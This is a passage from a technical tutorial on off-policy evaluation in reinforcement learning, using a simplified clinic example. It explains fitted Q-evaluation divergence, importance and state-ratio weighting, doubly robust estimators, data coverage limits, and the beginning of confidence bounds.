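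That set has to contain more than the true $Q$, because each round's regression must also be able to represent targets computed from the previous round's fit, which is not the true $Q$. The usual guarantees for FQE therefore assume Bellman completeness, which means that for any function in the set, the exact expected targets computed from it are also in the set. Adding more functions doesn't necessarily make the set complete, because the targets computed from each new function must be in the set too.

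van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, give an example where the set contains the exact answer and FQE still diverges. There are six "upper" states and one "lower" state. The regression can only choose a number $\beta$, and it predicts a value of $0.1\beta$ in every upper state and $\beta$ in the lower one. The correct choice is $\beta=1$. Each round of FQE changes the error in $\beta$ by a constant factor:

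$$\beta_{k+1}-1=m\,(\beta_k-1),\qquad m=\gamma\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi(x)\,\phi(x')]}{\mathbb{E}[\phi(x)^2]}$$

Here $\phi$ is 0.1 or 1 depending on the state, $x$ is a logged state, and $x'$ is the next state under the target policy. In this example $m$ is 2.103. An initial guess of $\beta=2$ becomes 3.1, then 5.4, then 10.3.

The cause is a mismatch between the log and the target policy. Upper states make up 95% of the log, but the target policy nearly always moves from them to the lower state. In those transitions the regression fits a prediction of $0.1\beta$ to a target close to $\beta$, which it can only do by making $\beta$ larger. Weighting each state in the regression by how often the target policy visits it raises the lower state's share to 79% and lowers the factor to 0.801, so the errors shrink toward zero.

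### Giving noisy transitions less weight

Ordinary FQE treats every transition as equally informative. Some are followed by almost the same future every time, while others lead to very different futures, so a single observed outcome says little about the average. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Variance-Aware Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, divide each squared error by an estimate of this noise:

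$$\hat w_h=\arg\min_w\ \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2+\sum_k\frac{\big[\phi_k^\top w-r_k-\hat V_{h+1}(s'_k)\big]^2}{\hat\sigma_k^2}$$

The vector $\phi_k$ describes the state and action, and $\lambda$ is a small penalty that keeps the fit stable. The variance estimate $\hat\sigma_k^2$ comes from two further regressions, one predicting the next state's value and the other its square. Weighting by inverse variance can greatly reduce the variance of the result. If two measurements have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their plain average has a standard deviation of 2.5, while their weighted average has one just under 1.

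The best earlier error bound assumed that the value of the next state varies as much as possible, up to the number of steps remaining. Min and colleagues replace this worst case with the actual variation, so their bound is never worse in its main term and is much better when outcomes are fairly predictable. In simulations with two states and 100 actions, their variance-aware method performed about as well as the earlier method over short horizons and outperformed it over longer ones.

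Their noise estimate has a floor, though. If the clinic scores each symptom-free week as 1, the weights are all equal unless the predicted value of the next state has a standard deviation above one symptom-free week. The theory also assumes that transitions and rewards are linear in known features. The method reduces variance but not the bias that arises when this assumption is wrong.

### Weighting states instead of episodes

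Importance sampling multiplies one ratio per decision because it compares the probabilities of whole episodes. A policy's value depends on less than that. If the mean reward depends only on the current state and action, it is enough to know how often the policy is in each state and what it does there. Let $d_\pi(s)$ and $d_b(s)$ be the shares of time that the target and behaviour policies spend in state $s$, and let $\omega(s)=d_\pi(s)/d_b(s)$. With $H$ decisions and no discounting,

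$$J(\pi)=H\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_b}\left[\omega(s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}\,r(s,a)\right]$$

Each reward now has only two ratios, one for the state and one for the action, however long the episode is.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with states arranged in a circle. If the behaviour policy steps clockwise with probability 0.9 and the target policy steps anticlockwise with the same probability, the mean squared weight of a ten-step episode is over a billion. But both policies spend equal time in every state, so $\omega(s)=1$ everywhere, and the mean squared weight of a single step is 8.1 at any horizon.

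In the simplified clinic, from the second week on, 60% of patients treated by coin flip have a low symptom score, compared with 76% under the doctor's rule. The state ratios are $0.76/0.60\approx1.27$ for a low score and $0.24/0.40=0.6$ for a high one. Combining these with the action ratios gives a mean squared weight of about 1.8, compared with 141 for the product of ten action ratios.

Here the state ratios came from knowing how the illness works. An analyst usually knows $\pi(a\mid s)$ and often $b(a\mid s)$, but has never seen the target policy run, so $d_\pi$ is unknown. It has to be inferred from a balance condition. In a process that has settled down, the weighted flow of arrivals into each state equals the weighted time spent there:

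$$\omega(s')=\mathbb{E}_b\left[\omega(s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}\;\middle|\;\text{next state}=s'\right]$$

When a coin flip assigns treatment, two thirds of arrivals at a low score follow a matching treatment, which has an action ratio of 1.8, and one third follow the other treatment, which has a ratio of 0.2. The previous week's state ratio averages 1, so the right-hand side is $\tfrac23\times1.8+\tfrac13\times0.2\approx1.27$, as it should be.

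The expectation looks backwards, from a state to whatever came before it. With two symptom scores there are thousands of arrivals to average over. If the state includes blood pressure, weight and a dozen laboratory values, no two patients arrive in exactly the same state, and each average has a single observation. Liu, Tang and colleagues get round this by checking the balance over groups of states. They multiply the imbalance by a test function $f(s')$, average over the log, and look for the $\omega$ whose worst imbalance over a whole class of test functions is smallest:

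$$\min_\omega\max_{f}\left(\mathbb{E}_b\left[\Big(\omega(s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}-\omega(s')\Big)f(s')\right]\right)^2$$

They also fix the average of $\omega$ at 1, because otherwise $\omega=0$ would balance perfectly.

The difficulty is then choosing the test functions. The class must be large enough that a wrong $\omega$ fails at least one test, but small enough that the search doesn't fit noise in the log. Liu, Tang and colleagues show that the loss controls the error in the estimated value if the class includes the target policy's true value function. That function is unknown, and FQE also needs its own function class to contain it.

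The remaining variance depends on how uneven the ratios are, and can still be very large if the target policy mostly visits states that are rare in the log. Bias comes from a poor fit of $\omega$ and from states that leave out relevant history. For the drug that wears off, weighting states by symptom score alone can't recover the effect of last week's dose, but the product of action ratios can.

### Correcting a prediction with weights

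Doubly robust estimation starts from a prediction and corrects it with weighted data. Suppose each patient needs only one decision, a coin flip decides who gets a drug, and the target policy gives it with probability 0.9. The true success rates are 0.7 with the drug and 0.4 without, so the policy's value is $0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.4=0.67$. The analyst's reward model $\hat R$ is right about patients without the drug but predicts only 0.6 with it, so its estimate of the policy's value is $\hat V=0.58$.

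The log contains evidence of the mistake, since treated patients do better than predicted by 0.1 on average. The doubly robust estimator averages the following quantity over patients, where $\rho$ is the importance weight:

$$\hat V+\rho\,\big(r-\hat R(a)\big)$$

Treated patients make up half the log and have a weight of 1.8, so the average correction is $0.5\times1.8\times0.1=0.09$. Untreated patients add nothing on average. The total is therefore $0.58+0.09=0.67$, which is correct.

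Now suppose the weights may be wrong too, and write $\hat\rho$ for the weights the analyst uses and $R$ for the true mean reward. With correct weights, $\mathbb{E}_b[\rho\hat R]=\hat V$ and $\mathbb{E}_b[\rho R]=J$. Substituting both gives the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[\hat V+\hat\rho\,(r-\hat R)\big]-J=\mathbb{E}_b\big[(\hat\rho-\rho)(R-\hat R)\big]$$

The bias is the average product of the error in the weights and the error in the model, so it is zero if either the weights or the model is correct everywhere. The table shows the average estimate when the analyst believes the coin gave the drug with probability 0.45 instead of the true 0.5.

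| | Weights alone | Model alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Model wrong | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Weights wrong | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both wrong | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The estimator does well even when both are slightly wrong, because their errors are multiplied and the product of two small errors is very small. It can do badly when both errors are large. Jiang and Li also point out that the reward model must be fitted to data other than the episodes used for the correction. Otherwise the model has already adapted to the noise in those episodes, and the correction becomes biased.

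An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With a perfect reward model, the variance per patient falls from 0.69 for importance sampling to 0.35. The remaining variance comes from the unpredictability of patients' outcomes, multiplied by the squared weights, and no model can remove it. If the clinic had given the drug to only 1% of patients, each treated patient would have a weight of 90, and the variance would be 17 even with a perfect model. For 1,000 patients, that is a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 0.02 when a coin flip decides who gets the drug. Only about ten of the 1,000 would have taken the drug, and the correction would depend almost entirely on them.

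### Many decisions

Jiang and Li extend the estimator to longer episodes by applying the one-step correction at every decision, working backwards from the end:

$$\hat J_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma\hat J_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Setting $\hat Q=0$ reduces the doubly robust estimator to per-decision importance sampling. The doubly robust variance formula separates the randomness of the logged actions from the randomness of rewards and transitions. A good $\hat Q$ removes only the variance that comes from the actions. The randomness in each step's reward and transition is still multiplied by the product of all the importance ratios up to that step.

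An alternative is to replace the product with the state ratio $\omega(s)$. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines state ratios and a value function in this way, and the estimate is accurate if either of them is. In the simplified clinic with 1,000 records, assuming a perfect value function and exact state ratios, the standard deviations are:

| Estimator | 10 decisions | 20 decisions |
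|---|---|---|
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Doubly robust, product of ratios | 0.024 | 0.14 |
| Doubly robust, state ratios | 0.005 | 0.004 |

The last row gets smaller as the horizon grows because longer episodes contain more weeks to average over. But the version with state ratios is less protected against bias. With known action probabilities, the product version is unbiased even if $\hat Q$ is poor and the recorded state omits something important. Such an omission can make both the state ratios and $\hat Q$ wrong, which can bias the version that uses state ratios.

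### The weighted version

Thomas and Brunskill reduce the variance of the product version by normalising the weights separately at each step. Their weighted doubly robust estimator is

$$\hat J_{\mathrm{WDR}}=\frac1n\sum_i\hat V(s^i_0)+\sum_i\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde w^i_t\Big[r^i_t+\gamma\hat V(s^i_{t+1})-\hat Q(s^i_t,a^i_t)\Big],\qquad \tilde w^i_t=\frac{w^i_{0:t}}{\sum_j w^j_{0:t}}$$

Normalising adds some bias when logs are small, as it does in weighted importance sampling. In their simulations, this estimator always had the lowest mean squared error of the estimators that use a full set of importance weights, including the ordinary doubly robust one. On a small grid navigation task, every other method's error was more than ten times as large. When variance is the main problem, reducing mean squared error tenfold would otherwise take ten times as many episodes. *More Efficient Off-Policy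 Evaluation through Regularized Targeted Learning* (2019) still treated the estimator as the state of the art three years later.

It didn't always beat the learned model. In ModelWin, where the model is accurate, the weights mostly multiply noise, and using the model alone sometimes gave a tenth of the error. Thomas and Brunskill therefore proposed MAGIC, which averages several estimates. Each estimate uses weights for the first $j$ steps of an episode and the model for the rest, with a different value of $j$. Increasing $j$ raises the variance but can reduce the bias. MAGIC chooses the mixture with the smallest estimated mean squared error.

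The model's bias is hard to estimate without knowing the true value, so MAGIC uses the distance from each estimate to a confidence interval around the weighted doubly robust estimate. With few records the interval is wide, so the estimated bias is small and MAGIC relies on the model. As the interval narrows, a biased model loses influence. In most tests, MAGIC roughly matched the better of the two estimators it combines. It beat both in a task where the early states were only partly observed, since it could use importance weights early in the episode and the model later. These were small simulated tasks, some designed to highlight the contrast between estimators, so the size of the gains may not carry over to larger problems.

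### Capping the state ratios

Most theory for doubly robust estimation with state ratios assumes that $\omega(s)$ never exceeds a fixed limit. In *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, Mehrabi and Wager (2024) point out that this assumption fails even for a simple queue. If the target policy brings in more customers, long queues become relatively more common under it, and the ratio grows without limit as the queue gets longer.

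Their truncated doubly robust estimator caps the estimated ratio at a level $\tau$. For one long record of $T$ steps, the estimate of the discounted average reward, $(1-\gamma)J$, is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(s_0)\big]+\frac1T\sum_{t}\min\big(\hat\omega(s_t),\tau\big)\,\rho_t\Big[r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The cap adds less bias here than in plain importance sampling because the weights multiply only prediction errors, which are small if $\hat Q$ is accurate. The cap also rises with $T$, so its bias disappears as $T$ grows.

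How fast the error shrinks depends on how often very large ratios occur. Mehrabi and Wager measure this with a number $\delta$ for which the probability that $\omega(s)^{1+\delta}\ge x$ is at most a constant divided by $x$. If $\delta$ is above 1, large ratios are rare enough that the mean square of the ratios is finite, and the mean squared error falls like $1/T$, as it does when the ratios are bounded. If $\delta$ is below 1, the mean squared error falls like $T^{-2\delta/(1+\delta)}$. At $\delta=0.4$, ten times as much data cuts it by a factor of 3.7 instead of 10. Both rates also require the product of the errors in the estimates of $\omega$ and $Q$ to be small.

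In one of their simulations, a chain of 20 states, the ratio is bounded but reaches about 19 trillion in the last state. Capping it gave a much smaller error than the ordinary doubly robust estimator at every record length from 500 to 62,500 steps. In a queue simulation with records of 500 steps, capping reduced both the bias and the variance when overlap was poor. All these experiments used the exact ratios, so they measure the benefit of the cap without any error from estimating $\omega$.

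### Fitting the ratios without Bellman completeness

van der Laan and Kallus estimate the ratios by repeated fitting, much as FQE estimates values, but without test functions. Their method is fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (FORE). It works with ratios for pairs of state and action, which absorb the action ratio, so it doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities. Let $\nu$ be the distribution of pairs in the log and $d_0$ the distribution of starting pairs under the target policy. The analyst begins by giving every logged pair a ratio of 1. Each round then moves the weighted log one step forward under the target policy, mixes in a share $1-\gamma$ of fresh starts, and fits new ratios to the result:

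$$\omega_{k+1}\approx\frac{(1-\gamma)\,d_0+\gamma\,(\omega_k\nu)P_\pi}{\nu}$$

$(\omega_k\nu)P_\pi$ is the distribution of the next pair when the current pair is drawn from the weighted log. This step leaves only the true ratio unchanged.

FQE can diverge because its two operations measure error over different states. The Bellman step shrinks errors measured over the states that the target policy visits, while the regression minimises errors over the states in the log. FORE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both operations. Moving the distribution forward multiplies the divergence from the true ratio by at most $\gamma$, and the fitting step doesn't undo this if the true ratio is among the candidates. FORE therefore does without completeness, in the sense that the set of candidate ratios has to contain, or nearly contain, the true ratio but not every intermediate result.

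The fitted ratios can weight rewards directly, serve in a doubly robust estimator, or weight the regressions in FQE. Weighting the regressions reduced the factor from 2.103 to 0.801 in the seven-state example. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) gives an error bound for weighted FQE in which errors in the weights are multiplied by the smaller of two quantities: how far the function class is from completeness, and (up to a factor for the horizon) how far it is from containing the true value function. Imperfect weights therefore add little error if either quantity is small.

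Van der Laan and Kallus also tested a problem with continuous states and actions, in which the function class contained the true value function but was not complete. With 10,000 transitions, the root mean squared errors were:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear FQE | 41,800 |
| FQE weighted by FORE ratios | 0.052 |
| Minimax estimation of the value function | 0.025 |
| Rewards weighted directly by FORE ratios | 0.428 |
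| Rewards weighted directly by minimax ratios | 0.319 |

FORE recovered the ratios more accurately than its competitors, but the most accurate value estimate came from a minimax method that never estimates ratios. FORE's ratios were far more useful for stabilising FQE than for weighting rewards. The test favoured all the ratio methods, because each one's set of candidates included the true ratio. Van der Laan and Kallus acknowledge that with weak overlap, many dimensions or a nearly deterministic target policy, estimating the ratio can be as hard as estimating the value function, or harder.

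None of this works if the target policy reaches states and actions that the log doesn't contain. For that case, the paper gives a version that estimates only the reward collected before the first such step (the stopped value). If rewards are never negative, this is a lower bound on the policy's value. The method also estimates the discounted share of time lost by stopping, which gives an upper bound. If the average reward per step is between 0 and 1, the stopped value is 0.50 and the lost share is 0.10, then the true value lies between 0.50 and 0.60, apart from estimation error. In simulations with 10,000 transitions and incomplete coverage, the median error in the stopped value was 0.007, while ordinary FORE, which cannot discard the missing part, was off by 0.315.

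## Data coverage and the limits on any estimator

Coverage is the extent to which the logged data contain the states and actions that the target policy would reach. It depends on the logging policy, the target policy and the environment, not on the number of episodes. If the clinic had never withheld the drug from very sick patients, ten million records would contain no examples of that choice, just as 1,000 would not.

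An estimator can have low variance even when the data's coverage is poor. A regression on this clinic's records would still predict what happens to very sick patients without the drug, by extrapolating from patients who were less ill. With ten million records, the prediction would hardly change from one log to the next, but it could be badly wrong. Variance can also be high when coverage is good. The coin-flip log covers everything the doctor's rule might do, yet ordinary importance sampling had a standard deviation of 3.0 at twenty decisions.

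### Concentrability

The usual measure of coverage is concentrability, a bound on how much more often the target policy visits a state and action than the data do. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a single target policy as

$$C=\max_t\,\max_{s,a}\ \frac{d^\pi_t(s,a)}{\mu_t(s,a)}$$

Here $d^\pi_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the target policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and $\mu_t(s,a)$ is the probability of the same pair in the data. In the simplified clinic, from the second week on, 68.4% of patients under the doctor's rule have a low symptom score and get the preferred treatment, compared with 30% under the coin flip. The ratio of these, 2.28, is the largest for any pair, so $C=2.28$ whether treatment lasts ten weeks or twenty. By contrast, the largest weight of a whole episode grows from 357 at ten weeks to about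 127,000 at twenty.

Because $C$ is a maximum, one pair that is rare in the log can make it very large, even if the target policy seldom visits that pair. The mean squared ratio is less sensitive to such pairs, and is about 1.8 in the clinic. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe it as a tighter measure. Some theorems need a stronger condition, a limit on the ratio for every possible policy. In the simplified clinic that limit is 3.

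### An action the log never contains

Suppose environments A and B differ only in the reward for one action in one state, which is 0 in A and 1 in B. The behaviour policy never takes this action. The target policy takes it with probability $p$, at most once per episode.

1. Every record that the behaviour policy can produce is equally likely in A and in B, so logs of any length have the same distribution in both.
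2. An estimator computes its answer from the log, perhaps with some randomness of its own, so its answers also have the same distribution in both.
3. The target policy's true value is higher in B by exactly $p$.
4. For any answer $x$, the errors $|x-J_A|$ and $|x-J_B|$ add up to at least $p$.

Any estimator's average error is therefore at least $p/2$ in one of the two environments. If $p=0.3$ and the rest of the policy's value is 0.40, the true value is 0.40 or 0.70. An estimate of 0.55 minimises the worst-case error, but it is wrong by 0.15 either way. The error can be larger if the unlogged action also leads to states outside the log, because the later rewards are then unknown too.

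The only way round the argument is to assume that A or B is impossible. The clinic might assume that withholding the drug affects very sick patients in the same way as moderately sick ones. That could be sound medicine, but the log can't test it. (Nor can a log test how a policy behaves after a trigger that the log doesn't contain.)

### An action the log rarely contains

If the behaviour policy takes the action only rarely, the log must be long enough to include it. An action with probability 0.001 is absent from 1,000 one-step records about 37% of the time, since $0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$. When it is absent, A and B are again impossible to tell apart. If the target policy takes this action half the time, every estimator therefore has a root mean squared error of at least $\sqrt{0.37\times0.25^2}\approx0.15$ in at least one of the two environments. A 95% chance of seeing the action at least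 once requires about 3,000 records. One such record is enough to distinguish A from B because the reward is fixed, but with noisy rewards the analyst would need many.

Jia and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why concentrability determines how much data an evaluator needs when there are few states and actions. They put a reward of +1 or −1 at the state where the ratio is largest and 0 everywhere else. It takes $1/\mu$ records on average to see that state once, and $1/\mu$ is at least $C$.

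### The smallest possible error with one decision

Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, ask how small the error can be in one-decision problems where the policies do overlap. Their answer is a minimax bound, a limit on the smallest mean squared error that any estimator can guarantee over a whole class of problems. They fix the mix of patients and both policies, and let the rewards vary. The mean reward for a given patient and action can be anything from 0 to $R_{\max}$, with a variance of up to $\sigma^2$. If patients' characteristics are continuous, so that no two patients are exactly alike, then for large enough $n$ the guaranteed error is at least

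$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_b[\rho^2\sigma^2]+\mathbb{E}_b[\rho^2R_{\max}^2]}{700\,n}$$

where $\rho$ is the importance weight. Importance sampling has a mean squared error of at most the same expression without the 700. In the worst case, then, no estimator can beat it by more than a constant factor, and the same is true of doubly robust estimation with a reward model that stays between 0 and $R_{\max}$.

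That constant is large. For 1,000 patients with one coin-flip decision each and outcomes of 0 or 1, the lower bound on the root mean squared error is about 0.0017, while the upper bound for importance sampling is about 0.045. The result is useful for understanding how the error depends on the weights and the number of records, but much less useful for estimating how large the error is.

The $\sigma^2$ term comes from noise in the outcomes, and the $R_{\max}^2$ term comes from having no way to generalise between patients. The proof randomly assigns each combination of patient and action a mean reward of either 0 or $R_{\max}$, so one patient's result gives no information about the next patient's. The $R_{\max}^2$ term disappears if the same kinds of patient recur often enough for the analyst to average their results. Importance sampling is also no longer the best choice if the analyst has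 a reward model that converges to the truth. Even a model that doesn't converge can help in practice. In the experiments of Wang, Agarwal and Dudík, doubly robust estimation with a simple regression easily outperformed importance sampling, although the two methods' worst-case errors differ by at most a constant factor.

### Well-spread features and exponential error

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, show that having a truth that is linear in known features and data well spread over those features is not enough for evaluating a policy over many decisions, although it is enough for accurate predictions in ordinary regression. They describe each state and action by a vector $\phi$ of $d$ features, with length at most 1, and assume that the value function of every policy is linear in $\phi$ and that the data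 have the best possible spread, in which the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ is $1/d$. Any algorithm may still need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples, where $H$ is the number of decisions, to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with 90% probability.

With $d=8$ and ten steps, their example has four ordinary states and one special state at each step. The log contains only the ordinary states, in equal shares and with both actions. The target policy starts in the special state, and every action there leads to the special state of the next step. The special state's feature vector is half the sum of the four ordinary states' vectors under action 1. The special state's value must therefore be half the sum of those four states' values, or twice the value of each if they are equal.

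At the last step, each ordinary state gives a reward of +1 or −1 with mean $r_0$, so the special state has value $2r_0$. One step earlier, action 1 leads from every ordinary state to that special state, so each ordinary state has value $2r_0$ under action 1, and the special state at that step must have value $4r_0$. Rewards in the special state make up the difference, but the log never contains them. After ten doublings, the policy's value is $1{,}024\,r_0$, which is 0 if $r_0=0$ and 1 if $r_0=1/1{,}024$. The analyst can distinguish these cases only by detecting a difference of $1/1{,}024$ in the mean reward, which takes on the order of a million records. With twenty steps, it takes on the order of a trillion.

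The error grows the same way the value does. Suppose an analyst runs FQE with linear regression on a million records of the last step, 125,000 for each ordinary state-action pair.

| Step | Standard deviation of the special state's estimated value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 |
| 9 | 0.006 |
| 7 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1.4 |

At step 10 the errors in the four ordinary states are independent and partly cancel. At step 9 and earlier, all four ordinary states lead to the same special state and so have the same error, which makes half the sum of their errors twice that error. The estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation is larger than the difference to be detected. Even an analyst who knew that all the last-step rewards had the same mean and pooled the million records would still have a standard deviation of about 1.0, so the regression is not the cause.

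In this example, the log covers the features perfectly but not the states. The target policy spends every step in a state that the log never contains, so its concentrability is infinite. The log provides information about that state only through linearity, which also doubles the error at each step.

*Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett, 2021) extends the construction to tasks with no fixed end. When $d\gamma^2$ is above 1, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with $d$ even if the smallest eigenvalue is $1/d$. If that eigenvalue is $\gamma^2/d$, which is only 2% smaller when $\gamma=0.99$, even infinite data may not be enough.

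### What whole episodes make possible

Good coverage of the states is not enough on its own. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct problems where concentrability is at most 16 for every policy and a set of just two candidate functions contains every policy's value function. The number of records needed to find a good policy still grows with the cube root of the number of states, and the construction extends to evaluation. Their log consists of separate transitions, some from states that no policy can reach.

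Jia and colleagues prove that evaluation can require exponentially many samples even when the log consists of whole episodes and concentrability grows only polynomially with the horizon. They assume the candidate functions include the target policy's value function, but not necessarily those of other policies. The difficulty comes from states that have equal values under every candidate function but different transitions. When there are very many states, hardly any appear twice in the log, so the analyst can't tell these states apart and has to treat them as one. Merging them produces a model whose concentrability can be exponential in the horizon, even if it is only of order $H^3$ in the real environment.

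Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2026), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, found a combination of assumptions that avoids exponential growth. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, an error of at most $\varepsilon$ takes

$$n\approx\frac{C_0^5\,H^7\,d^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

whole episodes, where $C_0$ is the concentrability limit for every policy.

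| Result | Value functions in the candidate set | What the log covers | Form of the log | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Foster and Kakade | Every policy's, linear | Features | Separate transitions | Exponential in the horizon |
| Foster and colleagues | Every policy's | States and actions, for every policy | Separate transitions | Grows with the number of states |
| Jia and colleagues | The target policy's | States and actions, for the target policy | Whole episodes | Exponential in the horizon |
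| Tkachuk and colleagues | Every policy's, linear | States and actions, for every policy | Whole episodes, known behaviour policy | Polynomial |

Like Wang, Foster and Kakade, Tkachuk and colleagues assume that every policy's value function is linear. They require the data to cover states and actions rather than features, and to consist of whole episodes rather than separate transitions. They also assume that the analyst knows the behaviour policy's probabilities. $C_0$ is infinite in the eight-feature example, so their guarantee doesn't apply there and the two theorems don't conflict.

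Whole episodes help because they let the analyst skip states where the choice of action hardly matters. Suppose one action pays 1 now and nothing later, while another pays 0.5 now and 0.5 later. Both are worth 1, so they can have identical features, and no linear function of those features can predict both immediate rewards. This breaks Bellman completeness, the condition that FQE normally needs. Tkachuk and colleagues let the behaviour policy act in states where the choice hardly matters. They add up the logged rewards until the episode reaches a state where it does matter. The modified problem satisfies completeness, but computing the sums requires the subsequent steps from the same episode.

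The analyst doesn't know in advance which states to skip, so the method considers many skipping rules. It discards those whose fitted values are too uncertain, then picks the one that changes the target policy's estimated value least across the logged states. This comparison uses the behaviour policy's probabilities. Nobody has found a computationally efficient way to do the search.

A sample size that grows polynomially can still be enormous. For the simplified clinic, with $C_0=3$, four features and an error of one symptom-free week in ten, the formula gives about 160 billion episodes. Ordinary importance sampling reaches a standard error of that size with about 6,000 episodes. The two formulas give the same number at roughly 60 decisions, when both require more than a quadrillion episodes. The theorem shows that exponential growth is avoidable under these assumptions, but it doesn't give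 a clinic a usable sample size.

Under similar assumptions, a good policy was easier to find than to evaluate. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, had already proved a polynomial bound for learning that does not require knowing the behaviour policy. The best policy has the highest value by definition, so a learner can choose the candidate with the highest value, but an evaluator has no such rule. However, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that whole episodes and completeness are not enough for learning when the log covers only the best policy, even if the candidates include the optimal value function.

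### Are the worst cases realistic?

A real clinic is unlikely to have a state whose features are half the sum of four others', with rewards tuned to keep every value function linear. That is a reason to doubt that exponential growth is typical. It is much less of a reason to doubt the argument about the missing action, which requires no tuning and depends only on the analyst not knowing one reward.

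Some evidence suggests that errors also grow outside constructed examples. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021) used features from neural networks already trained on the same task, which should be a favourable case. Errors still grew substantially on a range of tasks, and the methods were stable only when the log was extremely close to the target policy's own data. Good features therefore don't guarantee stable estimates, though these results don't show that the worst-case rate is typical.

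One reason offline evaluation may be easier in practice is that the target policy is similar to the policy that generated the log. Wang, Foster and Kakade compare the features that the target policy would meet one step after the logged states with the features in the log at that next step. If the spread of the target policy's features is at most $C_h$ times the spread of the logged features in every direction, their bound on the squared error contains the product of all the $C_h$. Over twenty decisions, this product is about 7 if each factor is 1.1 and about a million if each is 2.

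Another answer is to assume Bellman completeness, in which case the amount of data needed is polynomial when the features are well spread. This assumption rules out the eight-feature example, where the rewards in the special state make the true values linear but the intermediate values that a regression produces are not.

Amortila and colleagues offer a measure that an analyst can compute from the log. They study a method that solves a single linear equation for the coefficients of the value function, instead of fitting it in rounds. Assuming only that the target policy's value function is linear and that the equation has a unique solution, they prove that the error is at most a constant times

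$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\hat C\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}},\qquad \hat C=(1-\gamma)^2\,\phi_0^\top\hat A^{-1}\hat\Sigma\,\hat A^{-\top}\phi_0$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $\phi_0$ is the average feature vector at the start, $\hat\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ in the log, and $\hat A$ is the average of $\phi(\phi-\gamma\phi')^\top$, where $\phi'$ is the next feature vector under the target policy.

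In effect, $\hat C$ follows the target policy forward using the best linear prediction of the next features, and measures how well the log covers the predicted features. With few states and one feature for each state and action, its large-sample value is the mean squared ratio from the clinic example. In the eight-feature example, the predicted vector doubles in length at every step while the true one stays the same, which is the doubling in the table of errors. A large $\hat C$ therefore warns that the log may be inadequate, but a small one is reassuring only if the value function is linear in the features, including in states that the log doesn't contain.

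## Confidence bounds and tests before deployment

An estimate of 0.65 for the doctor's rule is a poor reason to adopt it if the error could easily be 0.3. Before giving up a treatment with a value of 0.60, the clinic needs to know how low the rule's true value could plausibly be. A lower confidence bound gives this limit, and the clinic can use it as a test by deploying the rule only if the bound is above 0.60.

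### Intervals for a value and for one patient

A point estimate is a single number for the policy's value. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from a log by a method whose ranges contain the true value for 95% of logs. A prediction interval is a range for the return of one new episode.

Suppose the clinic has treated 1,000 patients under the doctor's rule, with a mean return of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 0.58 to 0.62. A 95% prediction interval for the next patient covers almost the whole scale from 0 to 1, because patients differ that much. With ten times as many patients, the confidence interval would shrink to about 0.594 to 0.606, but the prediction interval would stay as wide.

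Conformal prediction is a common way to build prediction intervals. The analyst sets some episodes aside, measures how far each return fell from a model's prediction, and uses a high quantile of those errors as the margin for new cases. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) extends this to a target policy that didn't generate the log, when the actions are discrete. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) covers tasks with no fixed end. An interval for a single episode's return might help a patient decide whether to accept the treatment, but a clinic choosing one policy for everybody needs an interval for the policy's average return.

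### A bound from Hoeffding's inequality

Let $X_i=w_iG_i$ be the weighted return of episode $i$. These are independent, average $J(\pi)$, and lie between 0 and some largest value $b$. In the ten-decision clinic $b=1.8^{10}\approx357$. Hoeffding's lemma states that for any $s>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(X_i-J)}\big]\le e^{s^2b^2/8}$$

A lower bound of the form $\bar X-\varepsilon$ is wrong when the average $\bar X$ exceeds $J$ by more than $\varepsilon$. Markov's inequality and the lemma limit the probability of that:

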